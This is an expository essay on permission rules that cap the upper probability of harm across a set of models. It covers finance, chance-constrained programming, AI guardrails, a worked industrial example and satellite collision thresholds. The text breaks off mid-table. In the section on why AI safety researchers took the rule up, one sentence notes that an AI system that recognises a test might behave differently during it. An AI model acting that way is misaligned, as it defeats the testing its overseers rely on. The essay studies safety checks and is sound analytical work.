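# Thresholds on the upper probability of harm as permission rules

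## What the rule says and where it comes from

A threshold on the upper probability of harm is a rule for deciding which actions a person or machine may take when nobody knows which of several probability models is right. The decision maker works out the probability of harm under each model not yet ruled out, and allows the action only if the highest of these probabilities is no greater than a tolerance fixed in advance. Similar rules have a long history in investment and industrial planning, and AI safety researchers have more recently proposed this one as a check on what AI systems do.

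Suppose the probability that an action causes harm is 0.1% under one model, 0.5% under a second and 4% under a third. With a tolerance of 1%, the rule forbids the action, although it would pass under two of the three models. As long as the 4% model stays on the list, it makes no difference how much credence the decision maker gives it. Someone who averaged over the models might instead give the 4% model a weight of 10% and split the rest evenly between the other two. The average would then be 0.67%, and the action would be allowed. With the rest still split evenly, averaging would allow the action for any weight on the 4% model up to about 19%. The threshold rule's verdict therefore depends heavily on which models are on the list.

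### The rule in symbols

The harm event, H, is whatever outcome the rule is there to guard against: a collision, say, or an income too low to live on. It either happens or does not. The credal set, C, is the set of probability distributions that the decision maker treats as still possible, and in the example it has three members. Write P(H | a) for the probability that a distribution P gives to harm if the decision maker takes action a. The upper probability of harm is the supremum of these values over the credal set (the smallest number that none of them exceeds), and the lower probability is the infimum, the largest number that none of them falls below:

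U(a) = sup { P(H | a) : P ∈ C }

L(a) = inf { P(H | a) : P ∈ C }

In the example, U(a) is 4% and L(a) is 0.1%. The gap between them reflects ignorance about the models, not the randomness within each one. In *An introduction to optimization under uncertainty*, Shariatmadar, Wang and colleagues (2022) call the randomness aleatoric uncertainty, which no further experiment can reduce, and the ignorance epistemic uncertainty, which more information can reduce. Their survey defines a lower expectation that amounts to a lower probability, the smallest probability, over a set of distributions, that some quantity lands in a target region. If the target is "no harm", that smallest probability equals 1 − U(a), so setting a maximum for the upper probability of harm is the same as setting a minimum for the lower probability of safety.

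With t for the tolerance, the threshold rule reads:

permit a if and only if U(a) ≤ t

When the rule forbids a proposed action, the decision maker takes a default action instead, such as stopping, abstaining or asking a person.

Engineers would recognise this under another name. A chance constraint is a requirement that a bad event have at most a stated probability under one given distribution, and a robust chance constraint imposes the same requirement under every distribution in a set. The threshold rule is a robust chance constraint, because

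sup { P(H | a) : P ∈ C } ≤ t  ⇔  P(H | a) ≤ t for every P ∈ C

The supremum is the least upper bound of the values, so it is at most t exactly when every value is at most t. This equivalence would fail if "less than" replaced "at most" on both sides. For example, in an infinite credal set with harm probabilities of 0.9%, 0.99%, 0.999% and so on, every probability is less than 1%, but the supremum equals 1%.

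Adding a model to the set can never lower U(a), and removing one, with the others unchanged, can never raise it. Adding weighted averages of models already in the set does not change U(a), since an average cannot exceed its largest term.

### Permission is not yet choice

The rule returns the set of actions with U(a) ≤ t, which may contain many actions, one, or none. Arzac (1974) gives a small example in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, where an investor divides wealth between two risky assets under a cap on the probability of ruin, meaning final wealth below some survival level. The example uses only one probability distribution, so the upper probability is just the probability. If the cap is below 35%, no division of the wealth qualifies. At 35% many do, and the investor chooses among them by a second criterion, expected wealth, which is highest for the even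 split, at 0.89. A cap of 55% allows the investor to put two thirds of the wealth into the riskier asset, for an expected 0.97, and a cap of 75% allows all of it, for 1.12.

The rule therefore has to be supplemented when no action passes, and also when several do, since it doesn't determine which of them to choose. The second criterion for choosing among several could be expected benefit, as in Arzac's example, or something more cautious such as Gamma-maximin, which selects the action with the greatest lower expected utility (its smallest expected utility under any distribution in the credal set).

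When no action passes the threshold, the system needs a default, which carries its own risks. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller can't safely be switched off in the middle of a journey. They ask for a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state. If even the backup has an upper probability of harm above the tolerance, the threshold rule offers no guidance. A natural fallback is to take whichever action makes disaster least likely, and the history of the rule begins roughly with that idea.

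### Safety first, and heating oil

In "Safety First and the Holding of Assets" (1952), the economist A. D. Roy proposed that an investor should minimise the probability of falling below some disastrous level. Telser (1955), in *Safety First and Hedging*, made this probability a constraint instead, so that the investor maximises expected income subject to a cap on the chance of a low income. Atwood, Watts and colleagues (1988) set out both criteria in *Incorporating Safety-First Constraints in Linear Programming Production Models*. A third version, Kataoka's, fixes the cap and finds the highest income floor compatible with it. Telser's version is the direct ancestor of the threshold rule. It permits only the options that meet the cap, then selects the one with the highest expected return.

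Roy's criterion already contained something like a credal set. *A Comment on "Probability of Survival as an Investment Criterion"* credits him with showing that an investor can use the probability of survival without assuming any particular form for the distributions. The tool was Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. For a disaster level d below the mean, it gives

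Pr(income ≤ d) ≤ σ² / (μ − d)²

and this holds for every distribution with that mean and that standard deviation. Suppose mean income is 100, the standard deviation is 10 and disaster starts at 70. Chebyshev's bound is one ninth, about 11%. A normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same mean and spread gives about 0.13%. An investor with a tolerance of 1% would accept the investment under the normal model and turn it down under the bound. The bound is even a little worse than the worst case, since the exact upper probability over all distributions with that mean and spread is 10%.

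Atwood and colleagues show how much income such bounds can cost. In their example, a farmer divides land among carrots, celery, cucumbers and peppers, and wants at most a 25% chance of earning less than $60,000. They enforce the limit with an inequality that is tighter than the ones in common use. The resulting plan has an expected income of $66,002 and an actual probability of one in six of missing the goal. The plan chosen without regard to risk has an expected income of $77,996 and the same probability of missing the goal. The constraint therefore costs the farmer almost $12,000 a year in expected income without lowering the chance of missing the goal. The higher-income plan also meets the 25% limit, but it does not satisfy the inequality until the limit is raised to 35%.

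Chance constraints came from a different problem, that of scheduling heating oil production when demand depends on the weather (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958, *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*). According to a later account by Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, the client was Standard Oil of New Jersey, and the first model treated the problem as a game against nature, which assumed the worst possible weather. This implied a "clairvoyant malevolence" that did not seem to suit the weather. The company's policy was also to meet all demand, but some conceivable weather would create more demand than its resources could cover, as had happened several times before. A rule that had to hold without exception was therefore no use, so the modellers wanted one that would hold almost all the time.

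Charnes and Cooper (1959) developed the general method in *Chance-Constrained Programming*. In the 1972 account, the planner picks a decision rule that minimises expected cost, subject to certain conditions holding with probability at least α. The tolerance is then 1 − α. A planner with several conditions can impose the requirement on each separately or on all jointly. The joint version is stricter because several small risks can add up to a larger one.

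The formal statement assumes that the joint distribution of the random quantities is known, an assumption that later work relaxed. *Safety-First Rules under Chance-Constrained Linear Programming* brought the two traditions together by using Chebyshev-type inequalities to look for tolerance levels that depend little on the form of the distribution. Other methods specify a set of possible distributions explicitly. Shariatmadar and colleagues describe one such method, the p-box, which is a pair of cumulative probability curves that bound the true curve. The robust version of the chance constraint must hold for every distribution in the set, and for some sets control engineers can reduce it to a condition that a computer can check.

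The robust version brings back a weaker form of the adversary that Charnes and his co-authors had removed. This adversary can pick the worst distribution of winters in the credal set, but not the winter itself. A finite stock of oil can therefore satisfy a robust chance constraint if every distribution in the set makes a shortage rare enough, even though no stock would be enough for the worst conceivable winter.

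### Why AI safety researchers took it up

The guaranteed-safe AI proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof or a probability bound to show that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want this approach because they doubt that testing alone can show that a system is safe. Test results carry over only if the test situations resemble those in use, and a system that could recognise a test might behave differently during it.

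The weak point is the phrase "relative to the world model", because the model may be wrong. The proposal's formal definition allows for this by letting the world model return a set of distributions for each state and action, and it mentions credal sets by name. The specification gives each policy a value between 0 and 1, and the system qualifies if the verifier's result lies in "some permissible set". The threshold rule is one case of this definition, in which the value is the upper probability of harm and the permissible set runs from 0 to t. It may not be feasible to build an accurate and readable model of a person, so the world model can also list a set of possible human behaviours, and the verifier must then check the specification against every one. On the choice of t, the proposal says that the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation.

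Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply the idea to single actions while the system is running. The intended use is a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks those it judges too risky. They explain the reasoning with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could go wrong, because the correct member might be in the minority. The highest probability of harm that any member gives, on the other hand, cannot be lower than the correct member's. In symbols, if the true distribution P* belongs to C, then

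P*(H | a) ≤ U(a) ≤ t

for every permitted action. This is the main argument for the rule, and it depends entirely on the "if". Should the credal set leave out the truth, the inequality promises nothing, which is a reason to make the set large.

### Too cautious, or blind to benefits?

The first of two worries about the rule is that a large credal set can make it too restrictive. Each added model can rule out more actions, and with enough models, every available action will exceed the tolerance under at least one of them, leaving nothing permitted. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that theories, like members of a real committee, are not equally reliable, and they adjust for how plausible each one is. A needless refusal does little harm if the default is to ask a person who answers within a minute, but far more if the default is to leave a patient untreated.

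The other worry is that U(a) has no term for the good an action would do. An action with an upper probability of harm of 1.01% fails a 1% tolerance whether it would save one life or a million. Arzac states the problem precisely for investors, arguing that with a fixed cap, no gain in expected wealth, however large, can make up for a small increase in the probability of ruin. That conflicts with two axioms of expected utility theory, continuity (roughly, that a small enough change in probability never outweighs a substantial gain) and independence (that mixing two gambles with the same third one leaves the preference between them unchanged).

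In his two-asset example, the best portfolio under the 55% cap has an expected wealth of 0.97. If the investor could instead toss a fair coin to choose between the even split, with a 35% probability of ruin, and the all-in portfolio, with 75%, the overall probability of ruin would again be 55%, but expected wealth would be about 1.0. An investor who maximized expected wealth minus any fixed multiple of the probability of ruin would never choose the portfolio that is best under the cap.

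Arzac grants that advocates of chance constraints sometimes allow the cap's final level to depend on what a looser cap would gain. A fixed number still has an advantage. Dalrymple and colleagues value explicit specifications partly because regulators and other outsiders can inspect them and object, and a tolerance of 1% is easier to inspect than a full account of what every benefit is worth. But whoever fixes the number must do so before knowing which benefits it will rule out.

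## One industrial decision under five rules

A plant manager must choose how hard to run a machine whose pressure seal may be weak. The manager knows only that the probability p of a weak seal lies between 0.02 and 0.20, so the credal set contains one distribution for each value of p in that range. If the seal is weak, a full run is certain to injure someone, a medium run has a 1/2 chance of doing so, and a low run has a 1/4 chance. If the seal is sound, no run injures anyone.

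A run that injures nobody gains 10 units of utility at full power, 5 at medium and 4 at low. A run that injures someone gains nothing and loses 50. Stopping the machine is the default action and has a utility of 0 whatever the state of the seal. The expected utility of a full-power run is 10(1 − p) − 50p = 10 − 60p, and the same method gives the other rows of the table.

| Option | Probability of injury | Expected utility | At p = 0.02 | At p = 0.20 | Upper probability of harm |
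|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | p | 10 − 60p | 8.80 | −2.00 | 0.20 |
| Medium run | p/2 | 5 − 27.5p | 4.45 | −0.50 | 0.10 |
| Low run | p/4 | 4 − 13.5p | 3.73 | 1.30 | 0.05 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A manager who knew p could maximise expected utility by choosing a full run for p below about 0.129, a low run for p between about 0.129 and 0.296, and stopping for higher p. But the credal set has values on both sides of 0.129, so the manager can't tell whether a full run is best.

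The threshold rule uses only the last column. A tolerance of 0.01 permits only stopping. A tolerance of 0.05 also permits the low run, 0.10 adds the medium run, and 0.20 permits every option.

### Four rules that compare expected utilities

Under Gamma-maximin, the manager chooses the action with the greatest lower expected utility. Every run does worst at p = 0.20, where the low run is worth 1.30, stopping is worth 0, and the other two runs are worth less than 0, so the manager chooses the low run. Troffaes, in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, describes the rule as the best reply in a game against nature, where nature picks the distribution that hurts the player most. As in the robust version of the heating-oil problem, this adversary is limited. It can choose p but not whether this particular seal is weak.

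E-admissibility keeps the actions that maximise expected utility under at least one distribution in the credal set. Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* describes the credal set as a committee with one member for each distribution. Members who put p below 0.129 favour the full run, and members who put it higher favour the low run. No member favours the medium run or stopping, so E-admissibility keeps only the full and low runs.

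Maximality keeps an action unless a single alternative is better under every distribution. Here the committee votes on pairs of actions. Members with p above about 0.154 prefer the medium run to the full run, and members with p below about 0.071 prefer the medium run to the low run, so neither alternative has unanimous support against the medium run. Every member prefers the low run to stopping. Maximality therefore rejects stopping and keeps the full, medium and low runs.

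Interval dominance compares only the ranges of the options' expected utilities. It drops an option when the top of its range is below the bottom of another option's range. The low run has the highest bottom, at 1.30. The rule therefore drops stopping, whose expected utility never exceeds 0, and keeps the other runs, whose ranges extend well above 1.30.

In *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with introducing E-admissibility in 1974 and name the statistician Peter Walley as the main advocate of maximality. For Gamma-maximin they cite, among others, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who derived it from axioms in 1989.

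Maximality and interval dominance give the same result for the plant, but they can differ in other cases. Troffaes has an example with a coin that lands heads with a probability between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on heads and 0 on tails. A second pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. The first bet has the higher expected payoff for any probability of heads below 75%, so maximality rules out the second. Interval dominance does not, because the expected payoffs range from 1.12 to 2.80 for the first bet and from 0.93 to 2.78 for the second, so the ranges overlap, and no other bet in the example has a guaranteed expectation above 2.35. Interval dominance in effect compares one bet at its most favorable probability with another at its least favorable, even though the coin has only one probability of heads.

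Interval dominance is attractive because it takes little computation. With n options, it requires 2n calculations of a lower or upper expectation, while maximality requires n² − n. Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a first filter before one of the finer rules. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) applies it to language models. The model commits to an answer if its lowest probability is above the highest probability of each rival, and otherwise presents every candidate that remains.

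E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance all leave the plant manager with more than one option. According to *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), an analyst using these rules must add a convention for selecting or reporting one option before putting a single value on new information, such as an inspection of the seal.

### The disputed medium run

The medium run is maximal without being E-admissible. As Bradley points out, the two definitions differ mainly in the order of their quantifiers. E-admissibility requires one distribution under which the action does at least as well as all its rivals. Maximality requires only that the action do at least as well as each rival under some distribution, which can differ from rival to rival. The medium run beats the full run only when p is above 0.154 and beats the low run only when p is below 0.071, so it cannot beat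 both at any single value of p.

*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, gives a sharper example. One bet pays 1 if an event happens, a second pays 1 if it does not, and a third pays 0.4 either way. The probability of the event lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Maximality permits all three bets. Gamma-maximin selects the constant bet, because each of the other two could have an expectation as low as 0.25. E-admissibility rejects only the constant bet, because at every probability one of the other two has an expectation of at least 0.5.

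One argument against keeping the medium run uses a lottery. If the manager tosses a fair coin to decide between a full run and a low run, the expected utility is 7 − 36.75p, which exceeds the medium run's by at least 0.15 for every p in the credal set. Troffaes makes the same kind of argument about the coin bets, where a mixture of two of them is worth 2.40 for certain and a third bet, which is maximal, is worth 2.35 for certain. No lottery can beat an E-admissible option in this way.

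A manager who worries about injuries might object that the coin toss has an upper probability of harm of 0.125, against 0.10 for the medium run. But the odds can be changed. With a one-third chance of a full run and a two-thirds chance of a low run, the probability of injury is p/2, exactly that of the medium run whatever p may be. The expected utility is still higher, by at least 0.7. (An inspector who applied a tolerance of 0.10 after the draw would of course block the full run whenever it came up.)

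Bradley is not persuaded by the appeal to lotteries. If no lottery is on the menu, it is hard to see why the manager should reject an option for being worse than one. E-admissibility also permits medium when the only alternative is full, and when the only alternative is low, but rules it out when all three are available. Bradley thinks that an option acceptable in both smaller menus should remain acceptable in the combined one, and counts the reversal against E-admissibility.

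For the plant, the lottery argument seems the stronger of the two, since anyone can toss a coin or roll a die. Once all such lotteries are available as options, E-admissibility and maximality keep the same options, provided the credal set is closed and convex (it includes its endpoints and every average of its members).

The rules disagree in the same way about beliefs. Suppose the seal came from one of two suppliers, so that the credal set contains only 0.02 and 0.20. The answers for the plant do not change. Now suppose the manager must also report a probability that the seal is weak, and the penalty is the square of the error. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove a general result that covers this case in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*. Under E-admissibility, the manager may report 0.02 or 0.20. Under maximality, the manager may also report any figure in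 between, including 0.11, which is not the right figure for either supplier. Gamma-maximin gives 0.20.

### The one option the other rules reject

At a tolerance of 0.01, the threshold rule permits only stopping, the one option that all four other rules reject. The low run has a higher expected utility than stopping under every distribution in the credal set, by at least 1.30. The threshold rule therefore violates the principle from which Schervish and colleagues begin, that an option is inadmissible if some available alternative is better under every distribution. They select E-admissibility, maximality and Gamma-maximin for comparison because all three satisfy this principle.

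The threshold rule can conflict with the other four rules even when the manager knows p exactly. If p is 0.10, the credal set has one member, and the other four rules all reduce to maximising expected utility. They choose the full run, worth 4.00, over the low run at 2.65 and the medium run at 2.25. A tolerance of 0.05 still forbids the full run, because its probability of injury is 0.10, and a tolerance of 0.01 still forbids every run. The threshold rule's caution therefore comes partly from using the highest probability in the set and partly from the cap itself.

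A defender of the 0.01 tolerance can reply that the expected utilities beg the question by counting an injury as a loss of 50, when it may be much worse. We can calculate how much worse it would have to be to justify the tolerance.

### A tolerance that rises with the benefit

Take an action that gains g if it does no harm and costs L if it does, set against a default worth 0. (L here is an amount, not the lower probability L(a) from the previous section.) If a distribution gives harm the probability h, the expected utility is g(1 − h) − Lh, or g − (g + L)h. This falls as h rises, so it is lowest when h equals the upper probability of harm:

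lower expected utility of a = g − (g + L) U(a)

which is positive exactly when

U(a) < g / (g + L)

In a choice between one risky action and a safe default, Gamma-maximin is itself a threshold on the upper probability of harm, but its tolerance depends on what is at stake. The full run fails because its upper probability of 0.20 exceeds its tolerance of 10/60, about 0.167. The medium run fails narrowly, with an upper probability of 0.10 and a tolerance of 5/55, about 0.091. The low run passes, with an upper probability of 0.05 and a tolerance of 4/54, about 0.074.

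This tolerance rises with the benefit. If the full run gained 13 instead of 10, its tolerance would be 0.206 and it would pass. The tolerance also falls with the severity of the harm. If the loss from an injury were 500, the low run's tolerance would drop to 0.008 and the manager would have to stop. If the loss were 5, no worse than a bruise, even the full run would pass easily, with a tolerance of 0.667. A fixed tolerance of 0.05 permits the low run and forbids the other two in all of these cases, whether the harm is a bruise or a death.

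The formula also resolves the question about the 0.01 tolerance. Gamma-maximin would refuse the low run only if an injury cost at least 76. A manager who thinks 76 is closer to the true cost than 50 has a good reason to stop the machine, but correcting the cost estimate would express that reason more directly than lowering the tolerance.

Doctors have used a closely related formula for decades. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the idea to a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor who is unsure whether a patient has a disease should treat once its probability exceeds a threshold, which *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives as 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. In the plant, a run passes when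 the lowest probability that nobody gets hurt exceeds 1/(1 + g/L). This is the earlier condition, restated in terms of the probability of no harm. The medical rule uses a single probability, whereas Gamma-maximin uses the worst one in a set.

When the choice is between one run and stopping, maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance apply the same tolerance to the lower probability of harm. They keep the run if at least one distribution puts the probability of harm at or below g/(g + L). The tolerance here is 0.167, which lies between the full run's lower probability of 0.02 and its upper probability of 0.20, so these rules keep both the full run and stopping and leave the choice to the manager.

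If the default is worth d instead of 0, the tolerance becomes (g − d)/(g + L). Suppose that stopping the machine spoils a batch, so that d = −1. The medium run's tolerance is then 6/55, about 0.109, and the run is now better than stopping under Gamma-maximin. A fixed cap on harm would stay the same, even though refusing the medium run now leads to a greater loss.

Gamma-maximin is still not the obvious replacement. Troffaes mentions an argument by Teddy Seidenfeld that it goes wrong in sequences of decisions, and it requires a figure for L even for a single decision.

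### Choosing the cap, or choosing the price

Quaeghebeur, Shariatmadar and de Cooman, in *Constrained Optimization Problems under Uncertainty with Coherent Lower Previsions*, reach a similar formula from the side of engineering. They start with a planner who wants to maximise some quantity subject to a constraint, but who does not know everything the constraint depends on. It is then unclear what counts as a solution, since a plan may or may not satisfy the constraint. Their proposal is to turn the constraint into a payoff. A plan earns its normal value f if it turns out to satisfy the constraint. If it does not, it earns a fixed penalty value, which must be lower than anything the planner could get by complying. The lower expected gain of a plan is then

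penalty value + (f − penalty value) × lower probability of meeting the constraint

In the plant, the constraint is that nobody gets hurt, and the penalty value is −50. The value of the low run is therefore −50 + 54 × 0.95 = 1.30, as shown in the table.

When the planner knows only a range, the size of the penalty does not affect the Gamma-maximin choice. Suppose the task is to name the largest number that does not exceed an unknown Y, and the planner knows only that Y lies between a and b. Any answer above a has an upper probability of failure of 1, so the best answer under Gamma-maximin is a. A threshold rule with any tolerance below 1 also rules out every answer above a, but maximality accepts every number from a to b.

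The penalty and the cap differ when the planner has more information than a bare range. Quaeghebeur, Huntley and colleagues, in *Maximin and Maximal Solutions for Linear Programming Problems with Possibilistic Uncertainty*, contrast their penalty with the chance constraint of Charnes and Cooper, which fixes the acceptable probability of failure in advance. They also show that Gamma-maximin amounts to a search over possible caps. For each cap, the planner finds the most valuable plan whose upper probability of failure does not exceed it, then chooses the cap that gives the highest lower expected gain.

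For the plant, a cap of 0 leads to stopping, with a guaranteed expectation of 0. A cap of 0.05 leads to the low run, at 1.30, a cap of 0.10 to the medium run, at −0.50, and a cap of 0.20 to the full run, at −2.00. The best cap is 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.05, the threshold rule would lead to the same decision if the manager picked the better of the two permitted options, but someone would have to choose that tolerance beforehand.

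Machine-learning researchers have argued over the same choice, and Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) favour caps in *Position*. Developers who want a neural network to satisfy a requirement, such as a limit on unsafe outputs, often add a penalty term with a fixed weight to the quantity that training minimises. Ramirez and colleagues object that, for some problems, no weight gives the same solution as a cap. Their example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x no higher than some level ε. The correct solution is the point where sin x equals ε, but a penalty on sin x with any fixed weight moves the solution to one end of the range.

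Under a cap of 0.10 on the upper probability of harm, the medium run has the largest gain of the permitted options. If the cap is replaced by a penalty of c times the upper probability of harm, subtracted from the gain, no value of c makes the medium run the best choice. The full run is best for c below 40, the low run for c from 40 to 80, and stopping for c above 80.

Whether this counts against penalties depends on what the cap is for. Ramirez and colleagues restrict their argument to non-negotiable requirements. If the 0.10 cap is such a requirement, the full run is ruled out, the low run leaves some permitted gain unused, and the medium run is the correct answer. If the cap is only a convenient way to balance injuries against output, the penalty does better, because the medium run is not the best option at any value of p.

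Their practical arguments depend less on this distinction. A penalty weight has no meaning by itself because it converts one unit into another, and finding a good one takes trial and error. In one experiment that required at least half of a network's parameters to be zero, finding a suitable weight took seven training runs. Raising a cap is also more visible than lowering a penalty weight, which can look like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept, though, that penalties may be better for soft preferences.

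### When the gain and the injury fall on different people

The tolerance g/(g + L) weighs the gain against the injury as if one person received both, but in a factory they usually fall to different people. At p = 0.20, the low run has an expected value of 3.80 for the owner, who collects 4 with probability 0.95, and −2.50 for the worker beside the machine, who has a 5% chance of losing 50. Gamma-maximin favored the low run because these values sum to 1.30, but neither the owner nor the worker has that expectation.

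The problem gets worse as profits grow. If the full run gained 100, its tolerance would rise to 100/150, or 0.667, and Gamma-maximin would permit a 20% chance of injuring the worker because the owner would make more money. Under a fixed cap, the worker's protection does not depend on the owner's profit. This is probably the best argument for a fixed cap, and some safety laws exclude benefits from the decision by design.

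This argument supports less than it may seem to. A tolerance of 0.05 also allows the owner to impose an uncompensated risk, and paying the worker 2.50 would do more about that than slightly lowering the cap. If the worker loses a day's wages when the machine stops, some of the benefit the cap ignores is the worker's own. The argument hardly applies when the same person bears the risk and receives the benefit, as a patient does.

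Another defence of the cap is that nobody can say what an injury costs, which is a real weakness of Gamma-maximin. If estimates of L range from 40 to 100, the low run's tolerance falls from 0.091 to 0.038, and the verdict changes when L reaches 76. A manager with a cap doesn't have to estimate L. But the cap still implies a cost. A tolerance of 0.05 gives the same verdict as Gamma-maximin would if an injury cost 19 times the gain, which is 76 for the low run and 190 for the full run, although the injury is the same. Anyone who treats the cap as a rough estimate of the cost of injuries therefore has to explain why that cost should rise with the gain, a problem that doesn't arise if the cap is a limit on what the owner may do to the worker.

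It is easier to make a threshold rule account for severity than for benefits. The manager could set one tolerance for minor injuries, a lower one for serious injuries and a far lower one for deaths. The tolerances would then fall in steps as L rises, roughly as g/(g + L) does, without anyone having to state an exact value for L.

### Permit first, then maximise

The usual reply to the complaint about benefits is that benefits count in the second stage, when the decision maker chooses among the permitted options. Bradley compares using a rule that only rejects options to a vegetarian crossing the meat dishes off a menu, which does not imply that the remaining dishes are equally good.

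How well the two stages work together depends on what the second one counts. Under any sensible criterion, a manager with a tolerance of 0.05 chooses the low run over stopping. A manager who maximises the gain chooses the medium run at a tolerance of 0.10 and the full run at 0.20, and the full run's expected utility may be as low as −2.00. So the second stage should count harm again, because the cap may not have dealt with it. If the manager uses Gamma-maximin for the second stage, they choose the low run at every tolerance from 0.05 upward.

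Levi also proposed a two-stage procedure, but his first stage keeps the E-admissible options and his second uses Gamma-maximin to choose among them. For the plant, this gives the low run. Bradley repeats an example of Seidenfeld's in which the procedure behaves strangely, because adding a bet that the decision maker does not take changes the choice. One bet on a coin of unknown bias pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays £3 either way. Both are E-admissible, and Gamma-maximin selects the sure £3. If a third bet is offered that loses £1 on heads and pays £8 on tails, the sure £3 is no longer best at any bias, so the first stage removes it. Gamma-maximin then selects the £10 bet from the remaining two.

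This cannot happen with a threshold in the first stage and a fixed score in the second. An action's upper probability of harm does not depend on what else is available, so removing an option the manager would not have chosen makes no difference. That independence is very useful to a safety inspector who has to approve one action at a time, perhaps without a list of the alternatives.

What the second stage cannot do is bring back an action that failed the first, and the original complaint was about those actions.

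### What a wider credal set does to each answer

Suppose the manager becomes less sure about the seal, so the top of the range for p rises while the bottom stays at 0.02.

| Rule | p from 0.02 to 0.12 | p from 0.02 to 0.20 | p from 0.02 to 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-maximin | Full | Low | Stop |
| E-admissibility | Full | Full, low | Full, low, stop |
| Maximality | Full | Full, medium, low | All four |
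| Interval dominance | Full, medium, low | Full, medium, low | All four |
| Threshold, tolerance 0.05 | Low, stop | Low, stop | Stop |
| Threshold, tolerance 0.10 | Medium, low, stop | Medium, low, stop | Low, stop |

When the credal set grows, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance keep the same number of options or more. Troffaes counts this in their favour, since better information then narrows the choice. But Gamma-maximin usually returns a single option however little the manager knows. In the plant, that option changes from the full run to the low run and then to stopping as the credal set grows. Jansen and colleagues note that when the credal set contains every possible distribution, Gamma-maximin becomes the older maximin principle, which picks the action whose worst outcome is best.

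The threshold rule, by contrast, permits fewer options as the set grows, which is more useful for a safety check. The full run stays on the E-admissible list in all three columns because a committee member near p = 0.02 always favours it, even when another member puts the chance of injury at 40%. The E-admissible list gets longer as knowledge gets worse, so it does not protect against the worst option on it. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026), a health economics paper, leaves the choice between such rules to the decision maker's tolerance for ambiguity and conservatism.

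The threshold rule and Gamma-maximin depend only on the top of the range. If an inspection showed that p was at least 0.15, narrowing the range to 0.15–0.20, their results would stay the same. E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance would leave only the low run, because the other two runs had been included only on the basis of lower values of p.

When an option only just passes, a small rise in the top of the range can rule it out. The low run's upper probability of harm is exactly 0.05, the most the tolerance allows. If one more expert put p at 0.21, that upper probability would rise to 0.0525, and the manager would have to stop the machine. Gamma-maximin would keep choosing the low run until someone made a plausible case for a p of about 0.30.

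## Satellites on a possible collision course

Unlike the plant manager, who had a range of probabilities, satellite operators usually have a single figure for the chance of a collision. They move the satellite if the figure exceeds a fixed threshold. But poor tracking data can lower this figure, so a satellite may seem safer when its operator knows less about where it is.

Operators calculate the collision probability from two estimated orbits. Software predicts where each object will be when they are closest, and how large the error in that prediction may be. Objects in low orbit pass each other so quickly that analysts can treat their paths as straight lines and work in the plane at right angles to the relative velocity. In that plane, the estimated position of one object relative to the other is a point, surrounded by a bell-shaped cloud of possible error. The objects collide if their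 true separation is less than R, the sum of their radii, so the collision probability is the share of the cloud inside a disc of radius R centred on the other object. Here the proposed action is to stay on course, the harm is a collision and the default action is a manoeuvre.

NASA's tolerance for the probability of collision is 1 in 10,000. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, counted how often 28 spacecraft exceeded it between 2018 and 2023. Each spacecraft at 600 to 800 km did so about once or twice a year, and each one at 350 to 500 km about seven or eight times. Not every such alert leads to a manoeuvre. The European Space Agency (ESA) sets a threshold for each mission by weighing the risk avoided against the expected number of manoeuvres. According to Sanchez, Vasile and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment of Epistemic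 Uncertainty in Conjunction Analysis with Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 in low orbit generally removes around 90% of the risk with one to three manoeuvres a year. The burden of refusing permission therefore affects the rule only through the choice of tolerance.

SpaceX (2026) reports a far stricter threshold of 3 in 10 million, combined with some distance criteria, to the US communications regulator. Its Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, a rate of about 36 a year for each first-generation satellite and 46 for each second-generation one. For the same months a year earlier, de Selding, in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, gives a total of 144,404. The rise doesn't measure how much more dangerous the orbits have become, because the constellation grew and SpaceX lowered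 its threshold during the earlier period.

### Worse tracking, lower probability

Suppose R is 20 m, the estimated miss distance d is 200 m, and the position error has the same standard deviation σ in both directions. If σ is much larger than R, the cloud is about equally dense across the whole disc. The collision probability is then roughly the density at the disc's centre times the disc's area:

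collision probability ≈ (R²/2σ²) · exp(−d²/2σ²)

| Position error σ | Collision probability at an estimated miss of 200 m | Share of direct hits that a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would catch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.0027 | 99.5% |
| 141 m | 0.0037 | 99% |
| 1,000 m | 0.0002 | 50% |
| 2,000 m | 0.00005 | 0% |

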